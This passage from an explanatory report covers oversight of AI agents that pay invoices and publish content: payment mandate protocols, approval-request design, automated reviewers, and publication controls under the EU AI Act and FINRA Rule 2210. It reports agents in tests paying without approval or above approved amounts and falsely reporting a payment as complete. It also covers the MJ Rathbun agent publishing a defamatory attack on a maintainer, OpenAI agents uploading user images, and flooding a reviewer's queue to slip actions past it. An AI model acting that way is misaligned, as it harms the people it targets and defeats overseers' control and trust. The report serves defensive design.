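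Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is much closer to AP2. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, announced it in March as a joint development with Google that works alongside AP2. It links the identity of the cardholder, the instructions and the resulting purchase in one record. According to Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), the record has up to three signed layers:

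1. The credential provider vouches for the buyer and the key on her device. This layer lasts about a year.
2. The buyer signs either a finished purchase, which stays valid for about 15 minutes, or conditions for the agent, which last from 24 hours to 30 days.
3. If the buyer set conditions, the agent signs the actual purchase in two parts, one for the card network and one for the merchant. These last about five minutes.

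Software can enforce the conditions on amount, payee and merchant, but descriptions such as brand, colour and size only provide information. An agent told to buy size 9 shoes could therefore buy size 7 and pass those checks, unless the mandate also listed an item number specific to size 9. The concertgoer would have the same problem as under AP2, because a note asking for adjacent seats would not be binding.

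x402 is a payment protocol developed by Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its name comes from 402, the web's code for "payment required". A server answers the agent's request with a price, the agent signs a payment, typically in stablecoins, and the server delivers once it has confirmed the payment. The confirmation covers whether the money is good and is going to the right address. It doesn't cover whether a person authorised the purchase, so the agent decides what to buy within whatever limits its wallet has.

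x402 and AP2 are therefore complements more than competitors. AP2's documentation includes a sample purchase in which an absent buyer's agent pays through x402, and Forkast, a trade news site, places x402, AP2 and Verifiable Intent in a single three-layer stack.

| System | What it verifies | What it leaves to the agent | How far it is in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The buyer's approval, and whether the basket and payment meet her conditions | Drafting the conditions and choosing among purchases that meet them | Published specification, with samples that use mock payment providers |
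| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | That the agent is authentic | Carrying out the buyer's instructions correctly | Launched in October 2025; extent of use unclear |
| Verifiable Intent | The buyer's approval, and whether amount, payee and merchant meet her conditions | Matching descriptions such as size or colour | Draft specification; Mastercard planned to add it to its agent payment service during 2026 |
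| x402 | That the payment is valid | Deciding what to buy and whether the price is fair | Available for stablecoin payments; share made with a person's approval unknown |

There is little evidence of AP2 in use. Its documentation gives no count of real purchases and describes truly agentic transactions as something for the near future. Many shops also have no way to check a mandate yet. AP2 can run as an extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), through which agents and shops exchange product lists and baskets, but the extension is active only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*.

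DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that Mastercard completed agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand in April. This is evidence that agents have paid through Mastercard, but not that merchants there routinely check buyers' signed conditions. Demand may also be limited, since Mastercard says in a report on agent commerce that only one in ten people are willing to let an agent complete a purchase autonomously.

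### Standards work at the FIDO Alliance

Mandates will have limited use if every wallet and card network has its own format. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys (a replacement for passwords), is trying to develop common formats. On 28 April 2026, it announced that Google had contributed AP2 to this effort and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026).

Two working groups share the job. A new group on agent authentication deals with how people delegate actions to agents and how a service can tell a user's actions from an agent's. At launch, its chairs came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, and its vice-chairs from Amazon, Google and Okta. The payments group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing the specifications for purchases that agents start.

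FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both contributions as a foundation for the payments group to evaluate and develop further, so accepting them did not make them FIDO standards. The April announcement gave no date for a finished specification, and AP2's documentation still describes the protocol's standardisation as continuing within FIDO. Details such as the names of the conditions could therefore change.

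Visa's role as a co-chair makes a format that works on both card networks more likely. However, the chairs and vice-chairs all come from companies rather than consumer organisations. Companies that sell agents or process payments have strong reason to want proof that a buyer authorised a purchase, because it helps them when the buyer complains. They have less reason to add conditions that make more purchases fail, even when those conditions would benefit the buyer.

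Until there is a common standard, a firm that wants its agent to buy under signed conditions has to ask its wallet provider and main suppliers which conditions they check. It can then test those conditions by deliberately violating them, for example with a basket worth one dollar more than the maximum. If the purchase goes through, the firm should not rely on that condition.

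## Designing approval requests that people examine

An agent has to ask a person before making a payment that falls outside its signed conditions or is too large for it to make alone. Whether the person reads the request depends largely on how often the agent asks and what the request contains.

### When the agent should ask

An operator can require approval before each action, approve a whole plan at once, have the agent ask only when there are warning signs, or review the record afterwards. Suppose an agent has 100 supplier invoices to pay. The times below assume 33 seconds per decision, the median for volunteers shown a detailed request in the experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. The ten minutes for reading a plan and the ten warnings are guesses.

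| Form of review | Person's time for 100 payments | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | About 55 minutes | A wrong payee or amount on any payment | Errors late in the batch, when the person is tired |
| Before a whole plan | About 10 minutes | Payments that serve the wrong purpose or come at a bad time | Anything that changes after the approval |
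| On warning signs | About 6 minutes for ten warnings | Whatever the signs describe, such as a new payee | Wrong payments that look normal |
| Afterwards | About 55 minutes, or less for a sample | Duplicates and patterns across many payments | The first loss, which has already happened |

A person who must approve every action can stop any payment, but may spend only a few seconds on each decision. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action spent about eight seconds on each and approved the unrequested ones 40% of the time. About a third approved buying a $25 airport lounge pass, and a fifth let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling. No real money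 was at stake, and some participants may have approved the pass because they liked the idea of using the lounge.

People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single request. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of single requests. One reason may be that a plan shows the user what the agent is trying to achieve. A finance manager who sees "pay all 100 invoices today" can object that the company is short of cash until Friday. A request to pay one invoice wouldn't show her that the agent was about to pay the other 99.

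Approving the plan doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a research system, ACE, that asks for one decision on an abstract plan instead of prompting at every step. The coding agent Devin asks people to approve the plan and, later, the finished code. Payments also need a second check, and software can do most of it by confirming that the agent pays the 100 invoices on the approved list and no others.

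Checks partway through a long task can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Participants finished 13.54% faster when the agent paused for checks along the way than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the pauses. The study used a model to time the pauses, comparing how long a check takes with how long it takes to find an error and redo the work. A firm can't fix a payment to the wrong account just by redoing it, so it should also check before the first payment it couldn't recall, even if that slows the job.

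If the agent asks only when there are warning signs, the person gets fewer requests but still has to judge them well. In the simulated day, a second group of 44 people saw only the ten actions that an AI model had picked out. These included all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved those 46% of the time.

Sending a reviewer only some requests may still be safer than sending them all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for 25 requests and then tires. When the system sent 64% of actions to this reviewer, 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when it sent everything. The simulation assumes this fatigue, so it doesn't show how quickly a real reviewer tires. Both failure rates are high because the test used cases chosen to be difficult.

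Reviewing actions afterwards works when they are easy to reverse. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) accepts logging and later checks for low-risk navigation, but recommends a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval for high-impact actions. The reviewer should work from the payment provider's records, because the agent's report can be wrong. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "Pay", didn't look at the resulting page, and then reported seeing a message that the payment had gone through, although the payment form was still on the screen.

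Agents can also damage the review record. In an equipment-financing task in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, four AI models handled a case that already contained a review note. In 31 of 32 attempts, they replaced the note and lost its statement that the supporting documents were attached. An agent should be able to add to the approval record but not overwrite it.

### What a payment request should show

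Approvers often see a technical command when they need to see its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of its 290 incident reports. A payment request that shows only a function name and a recipient number has the same fault.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested how much better information helps people judge approval requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy individual invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a short request looks fine. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests in scenarios covering email, documents and procurement. They worked in four groups of 20, and each group saw a different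 screen.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

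Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Also stating the consequence may have helped further, but with groups this small the difference between the last two screens could be chance. Stating the consequence didn't help with violations that depended on several earlier steps, where people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen. Half of the requests in the study were harmful, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a clerk who sees one bad invoice a month.

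For the furniture seller's $4,000 invoice, a useful request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northfield Timber, account ending 4471; 14 earlier payments, none to this account | The payment order and the bank's records |
| Amount | $4,000.00, leaving $11,200 in the account | The payment order and the bank balance |
| Reason | 20 table tops, with links to the invoice, purchase order and signed delivery note | The agent's summary, with the original documents |
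| What is unusual | The bank details changed yesterday, and nobody has recorded a phone call to confirm them. Earlier invoices were for $1,100 to $2,600. | Software that compares this payment with past ones |
| If nobody answers | The money stays in the account. A second approver gets the request on Wednesday, and it expires on Thursday at 5 pm. The invoice is due on Friday. | The approval system's settings |

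The agent should write only the summary of the reason. If it also wrote the payee and amount, a mistaken or hijacked agent could describe one payment and make another. If the software can't find the delivery note, it should mark the note as missing, because an approver may take an empty field as a sign that all is well. The line on what is unusual has to stay short, since an approver who sees five trivial oddities on every request will learn to skip it.

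An unanswered payment request should lapse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. That could work for a calendar entry, but with bank transfers it would let any bad payment through while the approver was on holiday. If a request lapses, the supplier may charge a late fee or stop delivering, which is why the example brings in a second approver before the deadline.

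The approver also needs a way to explain a refusal. Some products let people attach comments to an approval decision, and a comment such as "the invoice is for $3,400" means the agent doesn't have to guess what was wrong. The agent should then submit the corrected payment as a new request.

### One approval for one payment

Approval to pay Northfield Timber $3,400 doesn't cover a payment of $3,600, or a second payment of $3,400 next week. AI models do not reliably stay within such limits. Some tasks in *Bank-World* required the agent to get approval for a specific action and amount. Google's Gemini took 12 actions without approval and paid more than the approved amount in five others. Anthropic's Opus took 11 actions without approval. OpenAI's Sol took eight, and made five payments that were $20.47 too low. In one attempt, Gemini read that its revised request was still pending, then transferred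 $51,800 when it had approval for only $43,650.

So something outside the agent has to match each payment to its approval. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a layer between an agent and its tools that can allow, block, alter or escalate an action, and can check whether an earlier approval covers it. For payments, the check can be simple:

1. When a person approves a request, the system stores the payee's account number, the amount, the currency, the invoice number and an expiry time.
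2. When the agent tries to pay, the system compares the payment order with that record and refuses it if anything differs.
3. After one successful payment, the system marks the approval as used.
4. At the expiry time, it cancels the approval if the agent hasn't used it.

Expiry matters because a payment can match its approval and still be wrong. In an example from *ActWithin* (2026), a finance agent must make four payouts, one of 12 units and three of 4 units each. Before leaving the agent unattended, the payer approves the original recipients and one alternative for each. The payer later decides to replace the recipient of the 12 units. Until the payment service can determine which plan applies, a compromised agent can send those 12 units, half the total, to the original recipient under a valid approval. A short expiry reduces the time in which this can happen. Cancelling the old approval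 as soon as the plan changes is better, if someone remembers to do it.

### The 1,053-tester experiment

Anthropic ran the largest test of whether people notice a dangerous request, and compared their performance with that of auto mode, the automated reviewer in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

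The testers stopped 143 of the planted commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89.0%). The reviewer's rate stayed flat through a session, while the testers' rate fell from about 17% to about 5%, as described earlier. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline compares testers who saw it early in a session with different testers who saw it late.

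Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands (937 − 800), and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

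A system that stopped a command whenever either of them objected would have stopped 943 (89.6%). Adding an inattentive person therefore raised detection by only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers also did worst on the commands that the reviewer allowed, stopping only 5.2% of them, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed instead of 6, so some commands were probably hard for both to recognise. Stopping 16 would still have brought the total to only 90.5%, while a person who stopped 80% of the 116 would have brought it to 97.8%. This is a good reason to save people's attention for the requests that software can't settle.

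These figures have serious limits. Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the post announcing that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. None of the commands was a payment or a public post. The post also omits how many safe commands either side wrongly blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier Anthropic test on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4%.

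Independent tests support parts of the result. In the simulated day, a model identified every unrequested action, including two small purchases and a public post, but the test covered only one script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested a different kind of gate, which tracks where the contents of each file came from. The gate cut successful attacks against one agent from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. When the gate had incomplete records and blocked whatever it couldn't evaluate, only 76.7% of legitimate tasks were completed. None of these studies compared finance staff with an automated reviewer on the same payments.

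### Whether automated reviewers should replace people

The overlap figures strongly support replacing people who approve routine requests. Removing all 1,053 testers would have let through six additional dangerous commands and spared the testers from reading any prompts.

Outside testing that Anthropic arranged is also encouraging, though less so than it first appears. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks meant to get past the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic fixed the weaknesses Apollo found. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack agents with hidden instructions, and none succeeded in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

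A language model that checks another language model may make the same mistakes. Anthropic reduces this risk by showing its reviewer only the user's messages and the agent's actions, so neither the agent's arguments nor instructions hidden in a web page reach the reviewer. But the reviewer also can't tell whether the agent found an identifier, such as the bank account number for a payment, in a genuine source or made it up. Ordinary code should therefore look up the account number in the firm's supplier records.

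A reviewer built on a different company's model might make different mistakes. *ScamWorld* (2026) tested web agents against online fraud and found 105 tasks on which different models named the same main concern but made opposite decisions. This suggests that they don't always make the same errors, but when two reviewers disagree, someone still has to decide which is right.

Automated reviewers are weakest at judging what the user meant to allow. Anthropic tested its reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It missed 17%, or about nine, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. It might treat "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's shared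 history. In all 52 cases, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so people who are paying attention to their own work can catch some of what the reviewer misses.

Agents that handle money make similar mistakes about consent. In *ScamWorld*, 317 of the 354 deceived agents that had voiced a concern gave the user's request as their reason for going ahead. Some treated a spending limit as approval of an unexpected fee. One decided to pay 200 roubles to release a withdrawal of 100. These agents were making the payments themselves, but a separate reviewer would also have to decide what the user had agreed to.

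People also object that nobody can hold a software reviewer to account, whereas a firm can ask a named approver why she released a payment, and can retrain or dismiss her. This is a good reason to keep an approver who has read the documents, but a poor one to keep a clerk who clicks through 200 requests a day, because holding that clerk accountable mostly gives the firm somebody to blame. The firm would do better to name the person who sets the software reviewer's rules, and to record which rule let each payment through.

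Large or unusual payments deserve the careful human review that Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes infrastructure. For routine payments, the automated reviewer is better than a person who doesn't read the requests. A firm can test this on its own payments, because many payment errors eventually come to light. For a few months, it can record which bad payments the automated reviewer flagged and which the human approver refused, then fill in the same four-way table as for the testers. If the approver caught almost nothing that the automated reviewer missed, she is probably getting too many requests.

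### A design for 1,000 payments a day

Suppose a company's agent proposes 1,000 payments each working day, one person has about 40 minutes to review them, and ten are wrong. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) found a money error in 119 of 960 test runs, or 12%, but some of its tasks were designed to trick the agents, so a working system should make fewer errors.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for the checks. Rules that forbid an action come first, then rules that allow it, and a person decides the remaining cases. The design below adds an automated reviewer and a later check of anything nobody read. Every figure marked "assumed" is a guess that the company should replace with its own figure.

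1. Ordinary code refuses duplicates and any payment above the invoiced amount. These were the most common failures in *Agent Money Benchmark*, with 55 runs each. The code stops six of the ten wrong payments and no correct ones (assumed), leaving 994.
2. Fixed rules send a person every payment to a new payee or a changed bank account, every new subscription, and anything above $5,000. That makes 12 requests, of which two are wrong (assumed).
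3. An automated reviewer checks the other 982 and catches one of the two wrong payments among them (assumed). If it wrongly flags 0.4% of correct payments, as Anthropic's did with coding actions (assumed to carry over), it adds about four false alarms.
4. The person reads 17 requests, of which three are wrong. At two minutes each (assumed), this takes 34 minutes. She catches 80% of the wrong ones (assumed), or 2.4 a day on average.
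5. The remaining 977 payments go out unread. The next morning, someone compares a random 20 of them with the invoices and the bank's records.

On average, 1.6 of the ten wrong payments get through each day, the one that nobody read and 0.6 that the approver missed. Reading all 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each would take her more than nine hours. If she then caught only 5% of the wrong ones, as Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions, more than nine wrong payments would get through.

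The filtering also gives her more reason to pay attention, because about one in six payments in her queue is wrong, compared with one in 100 of all payments. Someone who finds a real problem almost every day is less likely to assume that the next request is fine.

The queue is very sensitive to false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 3% of correct payments, the approver would get about 42 requests and need 84 minutes to review them. Anthropic's reviewer avoids this by using a fast filter to flag anything doubtful, then a slower check to clear most of the false alarms. The fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of actions. At this company, that rate would produce about 83 unnecessary requests a day.

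An attacker could also fill the queue on purpose. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulated this attack. A system that sent 88% of routine actions to its reviewer let a malicious action through 40% of the time once the attacker added 50 harmless requests. A system that sent 26% let none through until the attacker had added about 100. The company should therefore cap the queue at, for example, 25 requests per approver per day. The rest should wait unpaid or go to a second person. A sudden jump in the queue is a good reason to pause the agent.

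The morning sample will miss most individual errors. It covers about 400 payments a month, so if one payment in 977 is wrong, the company would find an error every two or three months. If the error rate among unread payments rose to 2%, the company would find about eight a month and know that its filters had stopped working.

When there are more requests than the approver can read, she should start with those that put the most money at risk. The money at risk is the chance that a payment is wrong multiplied by the amount the company couldn't recover. A $9,000 transfer with a 1% chance of being wrong puts $90 at risk. A $40 order with a 5% chance puts $2 at risk, or less if the shop accepts returns.

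## Checking what an agent publishes

When payment requests pile up, an approver can start with those that put the most money at risk. She can't rank public posts that way because they have no monetary amount. Someone has to read each post or decide in advance which ones can go out unread. The operator also has to build the approval gate, since posting sites generally don't provide one.

### A publication procedure

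Software can do part of each step below, but an editor has to make the judgements.

| Step | What software can do | What needs an editor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate drafting from posting | Keep the posting credential away from the agent and release only approved text | Approve, rewrite or refuse the text |
| List permitted destinations | Block uploads to any address that isn't on the list | Decide what belongs on the list |
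| Check claims about named people | Find names and hold the draft | Judge whether the claim is true, fair and necessary |
| Check for private data | Find phone numbers, card numbers and anything that matches the customer file | Recognise private facts in ordinary sentences and in pictures |
| Check for commitments | Flag dates and words such as "refund" or "guarantee" | Decide whether the firm can keep the promise |
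| Set a posting rate | Count posts and stop at the limit | Choose the limit, and find out why the agent reached it |
| Name the person responsible | Refuse to post unless the record contains a name | Read the text and accept responsibility for it |

The first step matters most, because an agent that holds the posting credential can skip the others. The operator can instead give the credential to a small program with no language model in it. The program stores the hash of each text the editor approves and posts only texts whose hashes match. The agent then doesn't need Google's broad permission to manage the business just to answer a review.

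Software finds most full names, but it also flags harmless greetings and misses that "the dentist on Mill Street" refers to a particular person. A workable rule is to let the agent address the customer by name and hold back any other mention of a private individual. The check for private data should run on the finished text, after the software has filled in any template, because a harmless-looking template can put a home address in the message, as happened with Muse's pickup message.

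A limit on how often an agent can post works like a spending limit, but it caps only the number of bad posts. If an agent can post two template replies an hour without approval, and someone checks the page every four hours, at most eight bad replies go out before anyone notices.

The operator should also limit how fast the agent reads. In October 2026 Meta's systems mistakenly took the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, offline around a weekend of planned events. Hutchinson (2026), in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*, quotes Meta's explanation that a Claude tool had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. Meta's automated protections classified this as bot traffic. An agent that posts nothing can therefore still get its organisation's account taken offline when the organisation most needs it.

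The person responsible should be one named employee, with a deputy for holidays. If neither is available, the firm should hold the draft. The record should include the name of whoever checked the post, the final text, the time and the documents they consulted. This establishes who is responsible for the post within the firm, but not who is legally liable for it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a project. After a surge of poor AI-written contributions, matplotlib began to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show they understood it. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, February 2026) describes how he closed a change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. He considered this routine, and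 he had also set the task aside for beginners to learn from.

The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The agent had gone through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. In the post, it accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and presented invented details as fact. It later published an apology but left the attack online. About a quarter of the comments that Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog.

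The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator ran the agent on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer, and gave it separate accounts to protect their own data. They also switched between AI models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

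His instructions, which Shambaugh published, were broad. The agent was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, submit the fixes and respond to comments, using scheduled reminders that it managed itself. It was also to set up a website and blog often about its work. SOUL.md, a file describing the agent's character, contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" when it was right, and to champion free speech. The section headed "The Only Real Rule" prohibited being an asshole or leaking private information and allowed everything else.

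The operator supervised the agent mostly through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its work, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he did not order the attack or read the post before it went out. After the agent told him about the negative reaction, he wrote only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and he has not explained why.

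### What remains disputed

Nobody outside can confirm the operator's account, because he is anonymous and has released no logs of his conversations with the agent. Shambaugh used the agent's public activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, to work out that it had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours in. That pattern and the speed at which the agent produced long, researched posts make it likely that software wrote and uploaded the text, but the operator could still have sent a short message telling it to retaliate.

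Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. These estimates are his alone, and he was the target, but he has published the evidence on both sides. That evidence includes a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which appeared within a couple of hours of the story going viral and would have given somebody a motive to stage the attack. Shambaugh thinks it more likely that opportunistic strangers created the coin.

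The operator's statement also includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", between a denial that he ordered the attack and a denial that he reviewed the post. He probably left out a "not", since the sentence makes little sense otherwise, but as written he admits to directing what the agent said.

It is also unclear who wrote the combative parts of SOUL.md. OpenClaw agents can edit this file, and the operator says he doesn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down appeared. Either way, rules about what an agent may publish shouldn't be in a file that the agent can rewrite.

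### Which step would have stopped the attack

Separating drafting from posting would probably have stopped the attack. Matplotlib already had this control for code, where the agent could propose a change but only a maintainer could accept it. The agent's own website had no such control. If the operator had reserved for himself the right to publish new pages, the attack would have stayed a draft until he looked at it.

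He had told the agent "dont ask me", so he might well have approved the post without reading it. The check for named people would have given him a specific reason to stop. Even crude software could have run that check, because Shambaugh's full name was in the title.

A stricter list of destinations might also have worked. The operator says he wanted the blog so he could follow the agent's work without getting messages from it, and a private page would have been enough for that. But the agent also needed to comment on GitHub to do its coding work, and it could have made the same accusations there, so comments would have needed the name check too.

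The other steps would have helped less. A limit on how often the agent posts can't stop a single bad post, and a filter for private data may let through information that is already public. If the agent acted alone, the instruction not to be an asshole also failed.

If Shambaugh's second scenario is true, the operator would have approved the attack, and only a second person could have prevented it. OpenClaw has no central server between the user and the agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), so no company could have held the post the way Mercury can hold a payment.

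A human editor can fail too. The technology news site Ars Technica covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh never wrote, and later admitted that AI had generated them. Comparing the quotations with his blog would have exposed the error. But Shambaugh had a named publisher to complain to, and he says Ars Technica withdrew the article and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. He considers this an example of accountability working. He had no comparable way to get a correction from MJ Rathbun's operator, whose identity he didn't know.

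### The images OpenAI's agents uploaded

On 25 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted to image-hosting sites 53 images that ChatGPT users had uploaded. Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, who knew that his agent published things, the company had not known about the posts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error*. The links weren't publicly listed, but anyone who has an unlisted link can usually open it.

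The users had allowed OpenAI to train models on their data. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that before training, OpenAI removes account details, and a filter strips out names, contact details and account numbers. Such a filter suits text, but a photograph can identify someone without containing a name. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people. It also said it can't link the images back to accounts, which protects the users but presumably means it can't notify them of the leak.

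OpenAI called this "not an appropriate use of this data". It said the uploads happened before it strengthened its safeguards in August, and that the hosting companies had helped it remove most of the images. OpenAI's review of what its agents have done will take months.

These research agents had no blog or social media page to run, so an editor waiting for drafts would never have seen the images. A program may upload a picture just to get a web address that another tool can open. The task's designer sees this as a technical step, but it puts the picture on someone else's server.

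Operators should therefore treat as publishing any transfer that puts material where outsiders can reach it, whether through an image host, a file-sharing link, a public code repository or a free online converter. They have to apply the list of permitted destinations to all of these channels and block any destination that isn't on it. Constantin also mentions that OpenAI's agents reposted public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. This revealed no secrets, but a company would still want to know what its agents are posting.

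Blocking uploads but letting an agent read any web page only partly prevents leaks, because the agent can send data out in the address of a page it requests. An agent that needs the open web is safer without access to customers' files. If an agent needs both web access and those files, the operator should also limit its reading to an approved list of sites.

### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

A European rule and an American rule already connect publication with human review. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires the deployer, roughly what this procedure calls the operator, to disclose when an AI system has generated or altered text that is published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

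The duty does not apply if the text has gone through "a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. It also does not apply to uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026).

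In those guidelines, the European Commission counts text as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people could read it, even if they have to pay. A company's blog would normally qualify, but an email to one customer would not. "Public interest" is broad, and Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* notes that the draft guidelines included health, the environment and consumer protection. DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of a financial firm whose AI system writes market commentary on investment issues of public interest. The firm has to disclose that AI wrote the commentary if nobody gives it a substantive editorial review.

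Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a firm that has to label its text can choose to use an EU icon, which comes in three variants. The label only shows readers how the firm produced the text. The text can still contain false claims, and the firm still has to obey data protection law.

### FINRA Rule 2210

In the United States, FINRA Rule 2210 covers what brokerage firms write to the public, and it requires approval rather than a label. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body that regulates these firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

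The rule defines a retail communication as a written message that a firm distributes or makes available to more than 25 retail investors within any 30 calendar days. Under paragraph (b)(1)(A), a suitably qualified registered principal must approve each one before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A registered principal is someone who has qualified to supervise part of the firm's business. The firm must keep a copy of the communication, the principal's name and the date of approval.

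An agent that emails the same text to ten clients a day passes the threshold of 25 on the third day, so a principal should approve the text before the first email.

The rule exempts posts in an interactive online forum from prior approval, as well as communications that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products or services. The firm must still supervise them, much as it supervises ordinary correspondence. An agent's answers in a live discussion may therefore not need prior approval, even though they are at least as hard to predict as an advertisement. A cautious firm would hold its agents to a stricter rule than FINRA's.

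The requirement took effect in this form in February 2013, long before firms had agents that could post. FINRA opened a general review of its rules in 2025, so a firm should check the current wording before relying on an exemption.

### Whether a cursory approval is enough

Suppose an editor approves 300 posts in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. Technically, a human has reviewed them, and the wording of Article 50(4) doesn't specify how carefully she must read.

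Under the Commission's guidelines, human review means a substantive examination of the content, including fact-checking, according to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*. Superficial, formal or automated checks don't count. The person or company with editorial responsibility must be publicly identifiable, and the exception lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor signs off. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, the guidelines are non-binding, but the Commission intends them to shape how national authorities enforce the Act. A court could read the article more leniently, but until one does, a publisher that relies on 12-second approvals should expect to have to label its posts.

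The same approvals might pass the formal test under FINRA's Rule 2210. The rule sets no minimum reading time, so a qualified principal who clicked "approve" before publication would have produced the required record. But the rule also requires communications to be fair and balanced and forbids false or misleading claims, whoever approved them, so the click would be a poor defence if a post turned out to be misleading. FINRA's supervision rule, Rule 3110, requires a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance, and a firm would struggle to argue that 300 approvals an hour meets that standard.

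Neither rule lets an automated reviewer replace the person, so a firm can only partly copy the arrangement that works for routine payments, where software may decide most cases alone. Software can still screen drafts first, so that the editor or principal gets 15 worth reading instead of 300.

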